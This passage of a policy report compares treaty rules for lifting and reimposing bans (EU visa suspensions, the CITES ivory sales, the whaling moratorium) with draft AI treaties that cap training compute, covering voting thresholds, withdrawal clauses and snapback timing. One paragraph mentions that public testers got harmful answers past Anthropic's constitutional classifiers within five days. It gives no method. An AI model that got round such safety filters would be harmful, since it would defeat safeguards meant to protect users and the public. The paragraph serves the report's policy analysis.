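Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Lucia also sell citizenship to investors. The five have issued an estimated 107,625 such passports, according to Times Caribbean's *EU GIVES FIVE CARIBBEAN COUNTRIES UNTIL 2028 TO PHASE OUT CBI PROGRAMMES*. In a letter of 25 June 2026, the Commission asked Antigua and Barbuda to end its scheme by 1 June 2028, and the Antiguan government says the other four received similar requests. SKNVibes' *EU Reportedly Urges Caribbean CBI States to End Programmes* (2026) reports that the Commission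 also wanted stricter vetting by September and planned to assess Antigua's response in a December report.

The Commission had not suspended any of the five by early December. The five countries had already introduced interviews, raised their minimum prices and planned a regional regulator. These reforms suggest the threat of suspension has had some effect, although the United States and Britain were also pressing the five. Closing the schemes is harder, because they are a major source of revenue. Caribbean News Digital's *Unión Europea exige a cinco naciones del Caribe eliminar los programas* reports that the five planned a joint mission to Brussels, and that Antigua's prime minister, Gaston Browne, said they could not simply abandon the schemes without another source of income.

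The threat of suspension also makes visa-free travel less valuable while it is still available. *Schengen At Risk* (Gandarez 2026) advises clients not to treat a Caribbean passport as a stable basis for access to Europe.

### How far the comparison goes

The EU has several things that an AI council would probably lack. The Commission has a permanent staff that collects data and drafts the measures, and border guards in every participating state have to apply them. A member state that thinks a suspension is unlawful can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul it, but cannot ignore it. In the Iran case, by contrast, each government decided for itself whether the sanctions had returned.

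The countries affected also have no vote. When EU governments reimpose visa requirements, they restrict outsiders and lose little themselves, whereas the members of an AI council would be restricting their own developers. Vanuatu and the Caribbean states need access to Europe much more than Europe needs access to them.

A related rule has been tested against a powerful country. Under Article 7 of the 2018 regulation, if an exempt country requires visas from citizens of any EU state and does not stop within 24 months, the Commission "shall adopt" a 12-month suspension of the exemption for all its citizens. The United States required visas from citizens of five EU states in 2014 and still required them from all five at the 2016 deadline. The Commission argued that a suspension would do more harm than good and did not adopt one. The Parliament took it to court and lost in September 2023, because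 the judges held that the Commission had discretion despite the wording. They might read "shall adopt" as leniently if 14 states demanded a suspension. A compute cap would have to bind the United States and China, and an official with this much discretion would probably hesitate to act against either.

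## Ivory sales and the whaling moratorium

Unlike the EU's visa rules, bans under wildlife treaties bind the states that vote on them, including those that want to hunt or sell the animals. Governments have fought over two such bans for decades. The parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned the international ivory trade in 1989, later allowed two large sales, and gave a committee the power to stop them. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982 and has never lifted it, but Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt whales.

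### Voting rules in the two treaties

CITES has about 185 parties. It prohibits commercial international trade in species on its Appendix I and allows trade with permits in those on Appendix II. Moving a population between the appendices requires a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. The IWC has 89 members and sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority of those voting. Abstentions do not count as votes in either body.

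Each threshold applies to both tightening and loosening a rule, so it protects whatever rule is already in place. In 1980, 70 percent of the votes were not enough to ban sperm whale hunting, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*. Harris, Botchwey and colleagues (2025) record in *CITES CoP20 Highlights* that majorities at the 2025 CITES conference in Samarkand supported loosening the rules for giraffes and tightening them for hyenas, but both proposals failed.

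| Proposal | For | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the killing of sperm whales (IWC, 1980) | 14 | 6 | 15 | Failed |
| Set all commercial catch limits at zero (IWC, 1982) | 25 | 7 | 24 | Passed |
| Take giraffes in eight African countries off Appendix II (CITES, 2025) | 49 | 48 | 65 | Failed |
| Put the striped hyena on Appendix I (CITES, 2025) | 75 | 47 | 82 | Failed |

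### The ivory sales of 1999 and 2008

After 1989 several southern African governments argued that their elephant herds were healthy and that selling ivory could pay for protecting them. In 1997 the CITES parties agreed that the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe were not at risk of extinction and moved them to Appendix II. South Africa's elephants followed in 2000, according to *Conservation and Sustainable Use of Wildlife*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. An annotation, a binding note attached to the listing, still restricted what the four countries could sell.

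The *Elephants overview* from IWMC, a group that favours wildlife trade, lists the conditions set in 1997. The three countries had to withdraw their reservations, which exempted them from the 1989 ban. The Standing Committee, a small body that runs CITES business between conferences, also had to agree on a way to halt the trade and return the elephants to Appendix I. It could do so if the countries broke the conditions, or if poaching or illegal trade escalated because legal trade had resumed.

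In 1999 the three countries sold about 50 tonnes of ivory to Japanese traders. In 2002 the parties agreed to a second sale of up to 60 tonnes from Botswana, Namibia and South Africa. The terms, reproduced in CITES (2025), required the ivory to come from registered government stocks and excluded seized tusks. The CITES Secretariat also had to verify that the buying countries had enough control over their own markets to prevent re-export.

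A compromise in 2007 enlarged the sale, let Zimbabwe take part and barred the four countries from proposing another until 2017. In return, the parties promised to develop a procedure for deciding on later sales. In October and November 2008 the four countries auctioned about 102 tonnes of ivory to Chinese and Japanese traders for roughly $15 million.

### The committee's power to stop the trade

Under the annotation, the Standing Committee can stop the trade partially or completely if an exporting or importing country breaks the rules, or if there are "proven detrimental impacts of the trade on other elephant populations". The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026) reproduces this wording.

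The committee has fewer than twenty voting members, chosen by the world's regions. It seeks consensus and otherwise decides by simple majority. Allowing ivory sales therefore required a two-thirds vote at a large conference, while stopping them required about nine votes in the committee. This is close to the asymmetric rule proposed for AI, though only the full conference can rewrite the annotation, as CITES's *Reservations entered after the 18th meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2022) explains.

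The committee is not known to have ever used this power to stop the ivory trade, and it would have had little chance to. The 2008 auctions took less than two weeks, and the ivory left Africa within months. By the time anyone could measure the effect on elephants, there was no international trade left to stop, because the tusks were already in China and Japan, where national law governed their carving and sale. China released its share to licensed workshops over several years and closed its domestic market only at the end of 2017. An AI model trained under a higher cap could likewise stay in use after the old cap returned.

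### Did the 2008 sale increase poaching?

Supporters of the sale expected legal ivory to lower prices and make poaching less profitable. Opponents of legal trade argue that it removes the stigma of buying ivory and lets smugglers pass off poached tusks as legal ones (National Geographic, 2016). Both effects are possible, and the sale's net effect on poaching depends on which was larger.

The main evidence comes from a CITES programme in which rangers record the elephant carcasses they find and how each animal died. In 2016 the economist Solomon Hsiang and the ecologist Nitin Sekar used these records to compare the years before and after the sale. They estimated that poaching jumped by about 66 percent when CITES announced the sale. Natural deaths did not jump at the same time, and neither did other likely causes of poaching, such as Chinese economic growth.

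Fiona Underwood and Robert Burn, statisticians who had worked with CITES data, disputed the finding. They argued that poaching had risen more gradually and that the jump depended on how Hsiang and Sekar averaged the sites, some of which reported only a few carcasses. Hsiang and Sekar replied that the jump remained when they gave the sites different weights.

Better statistics might not settle the matter, because every monitored herd was exposed to the same sale, leaving no unexposed herds for comparison. Chinese demand for ivory was also growing fast in those years and would probably have increased poaching anyway. An earlier study by Erwin Bulte and colleagues found little sign that the 1999 sale, which went only to Japan, had increased poaching. The two results are compatible if a legal sale does more damage in a growing market.

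The 2008 sale probably made poaching worse, but nobody has proved it to the standard the annotation requires. Hsiang and Sekar's study may be right, but it appeared eight years after the auctions and five years after poaching had peaked. An aerial survey published the same year found that savanna elephant numbers had fallen by about 30 percent between 2007 and 2014 in the countries with comparable counts, and restoring the ban could not have brought those elephants back.

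The parties could instead have let the committee stop the trade whenever the poached share of carcasses rose above a fixed level, whatever the cause. Sellers would then sometimes have lost income because of events in another country, but they would also have had a reason to care about poaching outside their borders. Such a test only helps if the sales are spread over years, since it can't stop sales that have already finished.

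### Later votes on ivory

The parties never adopted the procedure promised in 2007. They rejected it in 2016, according to IFLScience's *Wildlife summit rejects attempt to resume ivory trade*. Mongabay's *Bid to allow sale of ivory stockpiles rejected at wildlife trade summit* (2019) reports that Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe asked again to sell their stocks in 2019 and lost by 101 votes to 23. They had offered to follow a single sale with a six-year pause, according to Humane Society International, which campaigned against their proposal.

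At Samarkand in November 2025, Namibia asked to sell its registered ivory without any annotation. Botswana, China and Japan supported the proposal, but it lost by 81 votes to 22. A few days later, a committee of the conference agreed on a new annotation for the four countries' elephants, after the African states with elephants reached consensus (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 2 December 2025* (2025)). The new text, in force since March 2026, drops the terms for selling raw ivory. The Standing Committee can still stop the remaining trade in hides, hair, live animals and hunting trophies, and it no longer needs a proposal from the Secretariat to do so.

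The same conference relaxed a different ban by 111 votes to 7. Kazakhstan may now sell up to 30 tonnes of horn from the saiga, a steppe antelope, before the parties review the trade at their next conference. The horn must come from government stocks, and the Secretariat and Kazakhstan must first check the controls on both sides. Kazakhstan must also supervise the first shipment to each new buyer. The Standing Committee can stop the trade if it proves harmful to the saiga. Kazakhstan had negotiated extra safeguards with the United States, the EU and Britain before the vote.

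This fits the argument that members lift a ban more readily when they can easily stop the trade again. Namibia's ivory proposal would have removed the annotation and presumably the committee's power with it. But Namibia's rhino horn proposal lost by 70 votes to 31 even though it limited sales to verified partners and to 200 kilograms a year. Safeguards may persuade members who worry about how a trade will work, but apparently not those who think any legal trade encourages poaching.

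### A moratorium without an end date

The 1982 vote on whaling passed with one vote to spare. Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil voted against it, and five countries abstained, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. The IWC had 24 members when the sperm-whale vote failed in 1980, but 37 countries took part in the 1982 vote. Many of the new members had never hunted whales commercially. A high threshold of votes cast is easier to reach when supporters can recruit new voters, so the drafters of an AI council would have to decide who may join and when a new member may vote.

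The moratorium set catch limits for every stock at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter", as quoted in Today in Conservation's *Commercial Whaling Banned (1982)* (2020). The commission also undertook to assess the stocks by 1990 and consider other limits, but the ban would not expire if that review produced no decision. A little over a quarter of the votes could therefore keep the limits at zero.

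Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that a 2006 resolution calling the moratorium "no longer necessary" passed by 33 votes to 32. It had no legal effect, because changing the catch limits would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018 Japan asked the commission to allow hunting of plentiful species and lost by 41 votes to 27. Its proposal also included a plan to let a simple majority change the catch limits in some cases.

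The threshold for reimposing limits gives cautious members a further reason to refuse a hunt. If the commission allowed a small one and it went badly, a little over a quarter of the votes could block the return to a zero quota. In 2010 the commission's chair tried to avoid this with a ten-year plan for limited hunts. The members could not agree on it, partly because several governments would not accept any commercial quota.

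In the latest attempt, in Hobart, Australia, in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew it on the last day (Alberts 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). At the same meeting, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed. Greenpeace noted that Finland and Luxembourg, which support the sanctuary, were absent (Rhein-Zeitung, *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*).

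### How Norway, Iceland and Japan kept whaling

A member that objects to a new catch limit within 90 days is not bound by it. Norway and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Norway paused its commercial hunt in the late 1980s but resumed it in 1993, days after the commission again upheld the ban. It has continued the hunt since then and has remained a voting member of the commission.

Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection under American pressure over fishing rights. It then hunted under permits that members may grant themselves for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme in a case Australia brought. After the 2018 vote a Japanese minister hinted that the country might reconsider its membership, according to The Canary's *A big win for whales as a bid to resume commercial whaling* (2018). Japan left on 30 June 2019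 and began commercial hunting in its own waters the next day. It also gave up hunting in the Antarctic, so it has since killed fewer whales a year than in its last years as a member.

Iceland did not object in 1982, so the moratorium bound it. It left the commission in 1992 and later asked to rejoin with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium. The commission at first refused, but in October 2002 it accepted the reservation by one vote. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. A simple majority had exempted one state from a moratorium that would have taken a three-quarters majority to lift for everyone. A treaty with a high threshold for lifting a limit needs an equally high threshold for letting former members rejoin exempt from that limit.

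Japan seems to have left the commission once it saw no prospect of winning under any voting rule. In 2018 its side lacked even a simple majority, so it could not have lifted the ban under a simple-majority rule either. Japan had stayed in 2006, when its side did have a majority. The three-quarters rule probably mattered earlier, because it meant that Japan's side gained nothing by reaching a majority. Japan's departure also removed a vote for relaxing the ban, which made lifting it harder for the members that still wanted to.

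The moratorium has survived these exits. The catch fell from thousands of whales a year in the early 1980s to about a thousand or fewer in recent years. The ban was not the only cause, since whaling was already declining in the 1970s as stocks ran out and tastes changed, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026). Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly for economic reasons, including weak demand, but one ship sailed again in June 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026)). The Icelandic government now plans a bill that could permanently end commercial whaling there.

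### Why leaving helps whalers more than ivory sellers

CITES also lets a party opt out of a change by entering a reservation within 90 days. The party then counts as a non-party for trade in the species concerned. After the 2019 conference, eight African states sent reservations about the elephant annotation, though the Secretariat questioned whether they were valid.

However, a reservation is of little use to an ivory exporter unless another country will let the tusks in, whereas Norway can catch whales in its own waters and sell the meat at home. Japan, then the largest ivory market, accepted the ban in 1989, which left the southern African reservations with little value. The three countries later gave them up in return for a lawful relaxation of the ban. Whale meat exports also depend on the importing country. Iceland has exported the meat to Japan because both countries hold CITES reservations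 for the species concerned.

The southern African states have threatened to leave CITES, but none is known to have left. They still need the other parties in order to sell ivory, whereas Japan could hunt whales on its own.

A state that left an AI agreement could train models on its own territory, as Japan hunts whales in its own waters. If it depended on imported chips, and the remaining members controlled the supply and refused to sell, it would be closer to an ivory exporter. One departure could do far more harm than in whaling, because one dangerous model could affect every country that kept to the cap, while Norway's hunt does not endanger whales in other oceans. The withdrawal clause in an AI treaty may therefore matter as much as its voting thresholds.

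## What draft AI treaties say about relaxing and tightening limits

Three recent proposals for a treaty with a compute cap are detailed enough to compare on who can raise the cap, who can lower it and what happens if they disagree. None of them combines a high voting threshold for raising the cap with a low one for lowering it again. In two of them an official can lower the cap in an emergency, but the higher cap returns after thirty days unless governments agree to keep the lower one. Under a snapback, the lower cap would return unless governments agreed to keep the higher one.

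Those two come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In November 2025 MIRI published a revised version built around the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* describes that version article by article. The remaining proposal, Finke's, concentrates on how a cap should end.

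Both MIRI drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put runs above 10²² under supervision. About thirty models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so the cap would be well below the frontier. In the table, "book draft" means the earlier MIRI text and "two-state draft" means the later one.

| Rule | Who can relax it | Who can tighten it | What happens without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
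| Book draft: the cap | A majority of council members voting, on the Director-General's proposal | The same majority, or the Director-General alone for 30 days | The cap stays, and an emergency change lapses |
| Book draft: exemptions from the cap | Two-thirds of the council | Probably a majority | No exemption |
| Two-state draft: the cap | The United States and China together | Both together, or the Director-General alone for 30 days | The cap stays, and an emergency change lapses |
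| Two-state draft: one training run above 10²² FLOP | Both countries' inspectors | Either country's inspectors | The run does not start |
| Finke: the cap | The parties, by accepting conditions for raising it | No special rule | The cap ends after five years |

### Majority rule in the book draft

The book draft creates an agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms. No member has a veto. The agency's Director-General proposes changes to the training thresholds, and the council tries to reach consensus. If it can't do so within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. The quorum is ten, so six votes can be enough to raise or lower the thresholds.

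The voting rule is symmetric, but the Director-General controls the agenda. The draft does not clearly let the council change a threshold unless the Director-General has proposed changing it. A Director-General who thought the cap was already too high could therefore block a majority that wanted to raise it, at least until two-thirds of the council voted for a recall.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change a threshold for thirty days. Suppose a new training method makes smaller runs dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. A month later, the council splits seven to seven, with one abstention. The change has no majority, so the cap returns to 10²⁴. Under a snapback, the same vote would leave the lower cap in place because seven votes could not override it.

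The text does not stop the Director-General from issuing the same order again on the thirty-first day. If that were lawful, the lower cap could last until ten members voted for a recall, which would make the emergency power a kind of reverse vote. But the draft leaves disputes to the council, and a council that had just rejected the order would be unlikely to accept this reading.

The draft requires a supermajority to relax a training limit only when the council grants an exemption. A two-thirds vote can allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP for particular activities, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, if the Director-General deems them safe. The draft has no separate rule for ending an exemption, so its general majority rule presumably applies. A full council would then need ten votes to grant an exemption and eight to withdraw it, although the draft does not present this as an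 asymmetric threshold.

The two-thirds rule is also easy to get round. If eight members wanted to exempt a medical model but could not find two more votes, they could instead raise the cap for every kind of model, provided the Director-General proposed it. This makes the narrow, supervised relaxation harder to adopt than the general one, which is probably an oversight. Applying the two-thirds rule to any increase in the cap would correct it.

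An amendment to the main text needs every party's acceptance. If the council recommends one, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance, but a single rejection still defeats it. Only such an amendment can change the council's voting rules. If the parties came to think that six or eight votes were too few to raise the cap, one government could stop all the others from requiring ten. An asymmetric rule would therefore have to be in the treaty from the start.

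A state that thinks the cap is too high cannot lower it alone and has to persuade the Director-General and a majority. But any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits may take "protective actions", which range from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The council reviews these actions only afterwards.

### Two governments with a veto each

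The two-state draft reduces the council to the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. MIRI gives the two countries' large lead in AI as the reason, and expects other countries to join the agreement later, though perhaps never the council. Lifting a limit and reimposing it both require two votes, so neither government can reverse a decision alone.

A technical body updates the thresholds, subject to either government's veto, and its Director-General can again make emergency changes for up to thirty days. Suppose tests reveal that a model trained just under the cap is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks, and the Director-General lowers the cap. If China wants to keep the lower cap but the United States objects, the old cap returns after thirty days. Under a snapback, the lower cap would stay until both governments agreed to raise it. The draft doesn't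 make clear whether the United States could veto the change at once or would have to wait thirty days.

Consensus makes the cap as hard to raise as to lower, which helps anyone who fears pressure to relax it. But a fixed cap limits ability less as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than the level that GPT-4 was the first to pass. The draft bans much of the research that would cause this, and the technical body would test new models to see whether the thresholds still made sense. However, if some of that research continued despite the ban, a government that gained from it could block a lower cap.

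The rule for individual training runs is much stricter. A run above 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the cap, needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, wherever it takes place. Inspectors from either country can stop a run in France or India, whose governments have no vote.

This may give each government more power than the drafters intended. Suppose the two agree to raise the cap to 10²⁶ FLOP, and China later regrets it. China cannot lower the cap alone, but its inspectors can refuse every new run above 10²⁴. That would restore the old limit in practice, and no vote could override it, unless the agreement to raise the cap also changed the inspection rule. The requirement for inspectors' approval is closer to a snapback than anything in the rules on changing thresholds.

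China could use the same power to stop every run above 10²² FLOP. The United States would presumably respond by refusing Chinese runs, so each government has a reason to hold back, though an unrelated dispute could easily spread to the inspections. The power also ends once a run has started. The technical body can order a pause if it finds something alarming, but either government can veto its decisions. Under a literal reading, the United States could veto a pause and continue an American run that China could have blocked before it started.

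### A cap that ends after five years

Finke assumes an agreement between China and NATO members, with some countries outside the agreement having a smaller but real capacity to build advanced AI. It would run for five years, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for raising the cap and the parties would have to accept them. The conditions would cover rogue AI and catastrophic misuse or social upheaval. If the parties could not agree, they might extend the agreement by two years or end it.

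Finke arrives at this by comparing types of condition on four criteria. In order of importance, a condition should track the real danger, leave governments enough freedom, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. No type does well on all four. A fixed date, for example, is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly, and developers who expect the cap to expire can spend the last year preparing for a rush.

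A test of progress in safety research and in society's readiness would track the danger best, but nobody knows quite what it should measure. Finke's discussion of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers illustrates the difficulty. These filters are meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours of attacks, no tester obtained harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A council that had raised its cap because of the first test would have wanted to restore the old cap after the second.

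Experts could judge the evidence instead, but governments might not accept their verdict. A government worried mainly about mass unemployment could disagree with a panel worried mainly about rogue AI, or one might be more cautious than the other. Finke therefore leaves the conditions for later and requires the parties' consent, so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict.

Finke models the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding limits to a later agreement, the 1987 Montreal Protocol. But Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The limits would apply from the first day, and only the conditions for relaxing them would be settled later.

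The weak point of this plan is that the agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree otherwise. If all of them must agree, a single government that wants the cap gone can reject every set of conditions, refuse an extension and wait. The threshold for lifting the cap after five years is then in effect one government.

Finke suggests the consent of a chosen group of signatories could be enough. This would help if the likely objectors were outside the group, but the group would surely include the United States and China. The cap could instead continue until the parties accepted conditions for raising it. One government could then keep it in place permanently, and some governments might therefore refuse to sign. They may join only if the cap has an end date, particularly since Finke assumes nobody could force them to comply.

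### Leaving the treaty

Voting thresholds bind only the states that stay in a treaty, so a state can lift a limit for itself by withdrawing, as Japan did when it left the whaling commission. Finke surveyed how earlier agreements handled withdrawal, and the table includes most of those agreements. It differs from the survey in one figure, listing the three months' notice that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires rather than the six months Finke gives.

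| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months | North Korea in 2003, though many states do not recognise its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States in 2002 |
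| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
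| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months | Nobody |

Under the naval treaty, notice from one power ended the limits for all five. Most later treaties release only the state that withdraws. For a compute cap, the two rules would have much the same effect if the United States or China withdrew, because the other would be very unlikely to keep to the cap alone.

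The arms treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so it must give a reason, but the clause does not prevent it from leaving. North Korea also exploited the notice period. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, suspended it one day before it took effect, and argued ten years later that it had only that day left to serve. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring a state that revokes its notice to serve the full period if it later decides to leave.

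Finke recommends four months' notice because an outsider could suddenly acquire enough chips to train at the limit and start building a data centre to house them. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members with a much longer notice period could fall behind before they were free to respond. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a comparison that Finke cites.

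A short notice period protects members against outsiders but leaves them more vulnerable to one another. Because Finke's cap limits training but not construction, a government could build its data centres first, then give notice of withdrawal and start a very large training run four months later. The other members would have those four months to persuade it to stay or to prepare their own runs.

Both MIRI drafts require twelve months' notice of withdrawal and are designed to make withdrawing useless to a state that wants to train larger models. In the version published by If Anyone Builds It, the departing state must move its large AI chip clusters and chip-making equipment to agency-approved sites abroad or permanently disable them. After withdrawing, it may still face protective actions if it seems to be developing superintelligence.

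A state that obeyed these terms could not lift the limit by leaving, but it would have little reason to obey them. It would lose its chips if it left lawfully, but could keep them by staying and cheating unless it was caught. It could also announce that it was leaving and keep the chips, and the other parties would then have to accept this or attack a nuclear power. The clause would be least effective against the two countries whose departure matters most, and most effective against countries that depend on imported chips.

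Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI. Even then, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would let a state leave if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state could also leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee and that radically alters their remaining obligations. Finke thinks an outsider's chance to overtake the signatories might qualify, but that argument would be hard to make if the negotiators had already discussed the danger, as Finke invites them to do.

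### Limits that officials revise

Other proposals rely more on officials and regular reviews. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several of them. Their compute thresholds range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, in a plan by the campaign group PauseAI. Some plans set more than one threshold. In Tolga Bilge's, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

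Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their compute cap, because better algorithms make any fixed cap less effective. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for a review every couple of months. If a review ends in disagreement, the cap stays the same unless the treaty also makes it lapse or fall on a schedule.

Domestic rules have left such revisions to officials, who can act faster than a conference. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and let the Secretary of Commerce change that figure. President Trump revoked the whole order on his own authority in January 2025.

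Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Officials would therefore decide when to tighten limits, without a vote of states. They might not use this power. The two officials who could restore sanctions on Yugoslavia never did, and a safety institute funded by its own government might be slow to halt that country's leading company.

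Much would also depend on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence that a system is safe. If officials had to prove danger instead, development would continue whenever the evidence was unclear, as it usually is at present. For example, a model that can answer hard questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Britain's institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Because developers could rarely prove safety and officials could rarely prove danger, the burden of proof would work much like a default for whether development continues.

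### The missing exit plan

Some people who favour continued but controlled AI development object that the MIRI drafts have no exit plan. Neither draft specifies the conditions that must be met before governments raise the cap. Finke reports that some see the lack of agreement on those conditions as an obstacle to any treaty.

Defenders reply that the drafts create a body that can change the rules and let developers proceed once they can present convincing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They argue that the body's members will know far more than anyone drafting a treaty today, so detailed conditions written now would be guesswork.

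Critics also argue that the treaty would delay its own end, because researchers learn a good deal about making AI safe by studying capable models, and the drafts ban larger models along with much of the research that produces them. Defenders answer that safety researchers could apply for exemptions, which both drafts allow. But the book draft requires two-thirds of the council to approve an exemption, and the two-state draft lets either government veto one, which it might do if it suspects that the other's safety research is really a way to get ahead.

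The defenders seem to be right about detailed conditions, and Finke's plan to write them later rests on much the same view. Their reply is less convincing about the body that would decide. Under the two-state draft, the halt ends only when Washington and Beijing are both satisfied at the same time. A government that is behind in AI could keep asking for another year of research, and no agreed standard would require it to say what was still missing.

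MIRI's researchers suggest some conditions in the report that accompanies the two-state draft. According to Finke, these include an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong safeguards against misuse, and a globally monitored development project. The treaty's articles do not contain these conditions, so neither government would have to vote for a higher cap once they were met. Finke warns that if the articles did require a joint project that included a particular country, that country would gain considerable influence over how long the agreement lasted. It could keep the cap in force without casting a vote, by declining to join the project.

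## How a snapback would work for a cap on AI training

Suppose a council of fifteen states has capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in both MIRI drafts, and votes ten to five to raise the cap to 10²⁵. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that two existing models fall between these caps, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. A year later, one member sends a notice that models trained under the higher cap have proved dangerous. The treaty has the same deadline as the Iran deal, so the old cap returns thirty days after the notice unless ten members vote to keep the new one.

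### A training run can finish before the clock does

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so developers get less than that. If they get 40 percent of it, ten thousand H100s would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. A developer that started on the day of the notice would finish about 18 hours before the old cap returned.

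With 100,000 chips the same run takes about three days, and the developer could complete ten of them before the deadline.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Full 10²⁵ runs in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 1 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 10 |

Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. They estimate that such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 chips would cost roughly $310 million and 100,000 about $3 billion. The danger during the thirty days therefore comes from a fairly small number of large data centres. Very large clusters may fall short of 40 percent, but newer chips are faster than the H100.

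Even a short delay before the cap returns can leave time for a training run. The sanctions on Yugoslavia would have returned about five days after a report, which is longer than a run on 100,000 chips would take. Copying the whole Iranian procedure, including its 35 days of dispute stages, would leave time for 22 such runs.

The treaty could also limit how fast anyone may train. A developer with fewer than about 9,750 H100s could not start a 10²⁵ run on the day of the notice and finish it within thirty days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions that regulatory proposals use a cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. That would be too loose here, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s would fall just below it.

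### Freezing large runs when the notice arrives

An interim freeze would solve most of this problem. From the moment of the notice, nobody could start a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run already past that size would stop until the override vote. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so they could later resume where they stopped. Their main loss would be chip time. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, leaving 10,000 of them idle for thirty days costs about $14 million. The loss would be smaller if the chips did other work in the meantime.

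The freeze also changes who gains from delay. Without it, developers would benefit from every day before the vote, and a friendly government could prolong the debate to help them. The freeze gives supporters of the higher cap a reason to want a quick vote. The treaty should let them hold one as soon as they have ten votes, so that a baseless notice delays developers by days rather than a month.

A run that had reached 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would leave a checkpoint trained with more compute than the old cap allowed. Because the unfinished model might be usable, the developer would have to lock the checkpoint away until the vote.

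### What a restored cap can bring back

The Iran snapback restored other countries' penalties on a single target, but members of an AI council would be reimposing limits on themselves. The countries with the largest AI companies would give up the most, while a member with no frontier developers would give up almost nothing.

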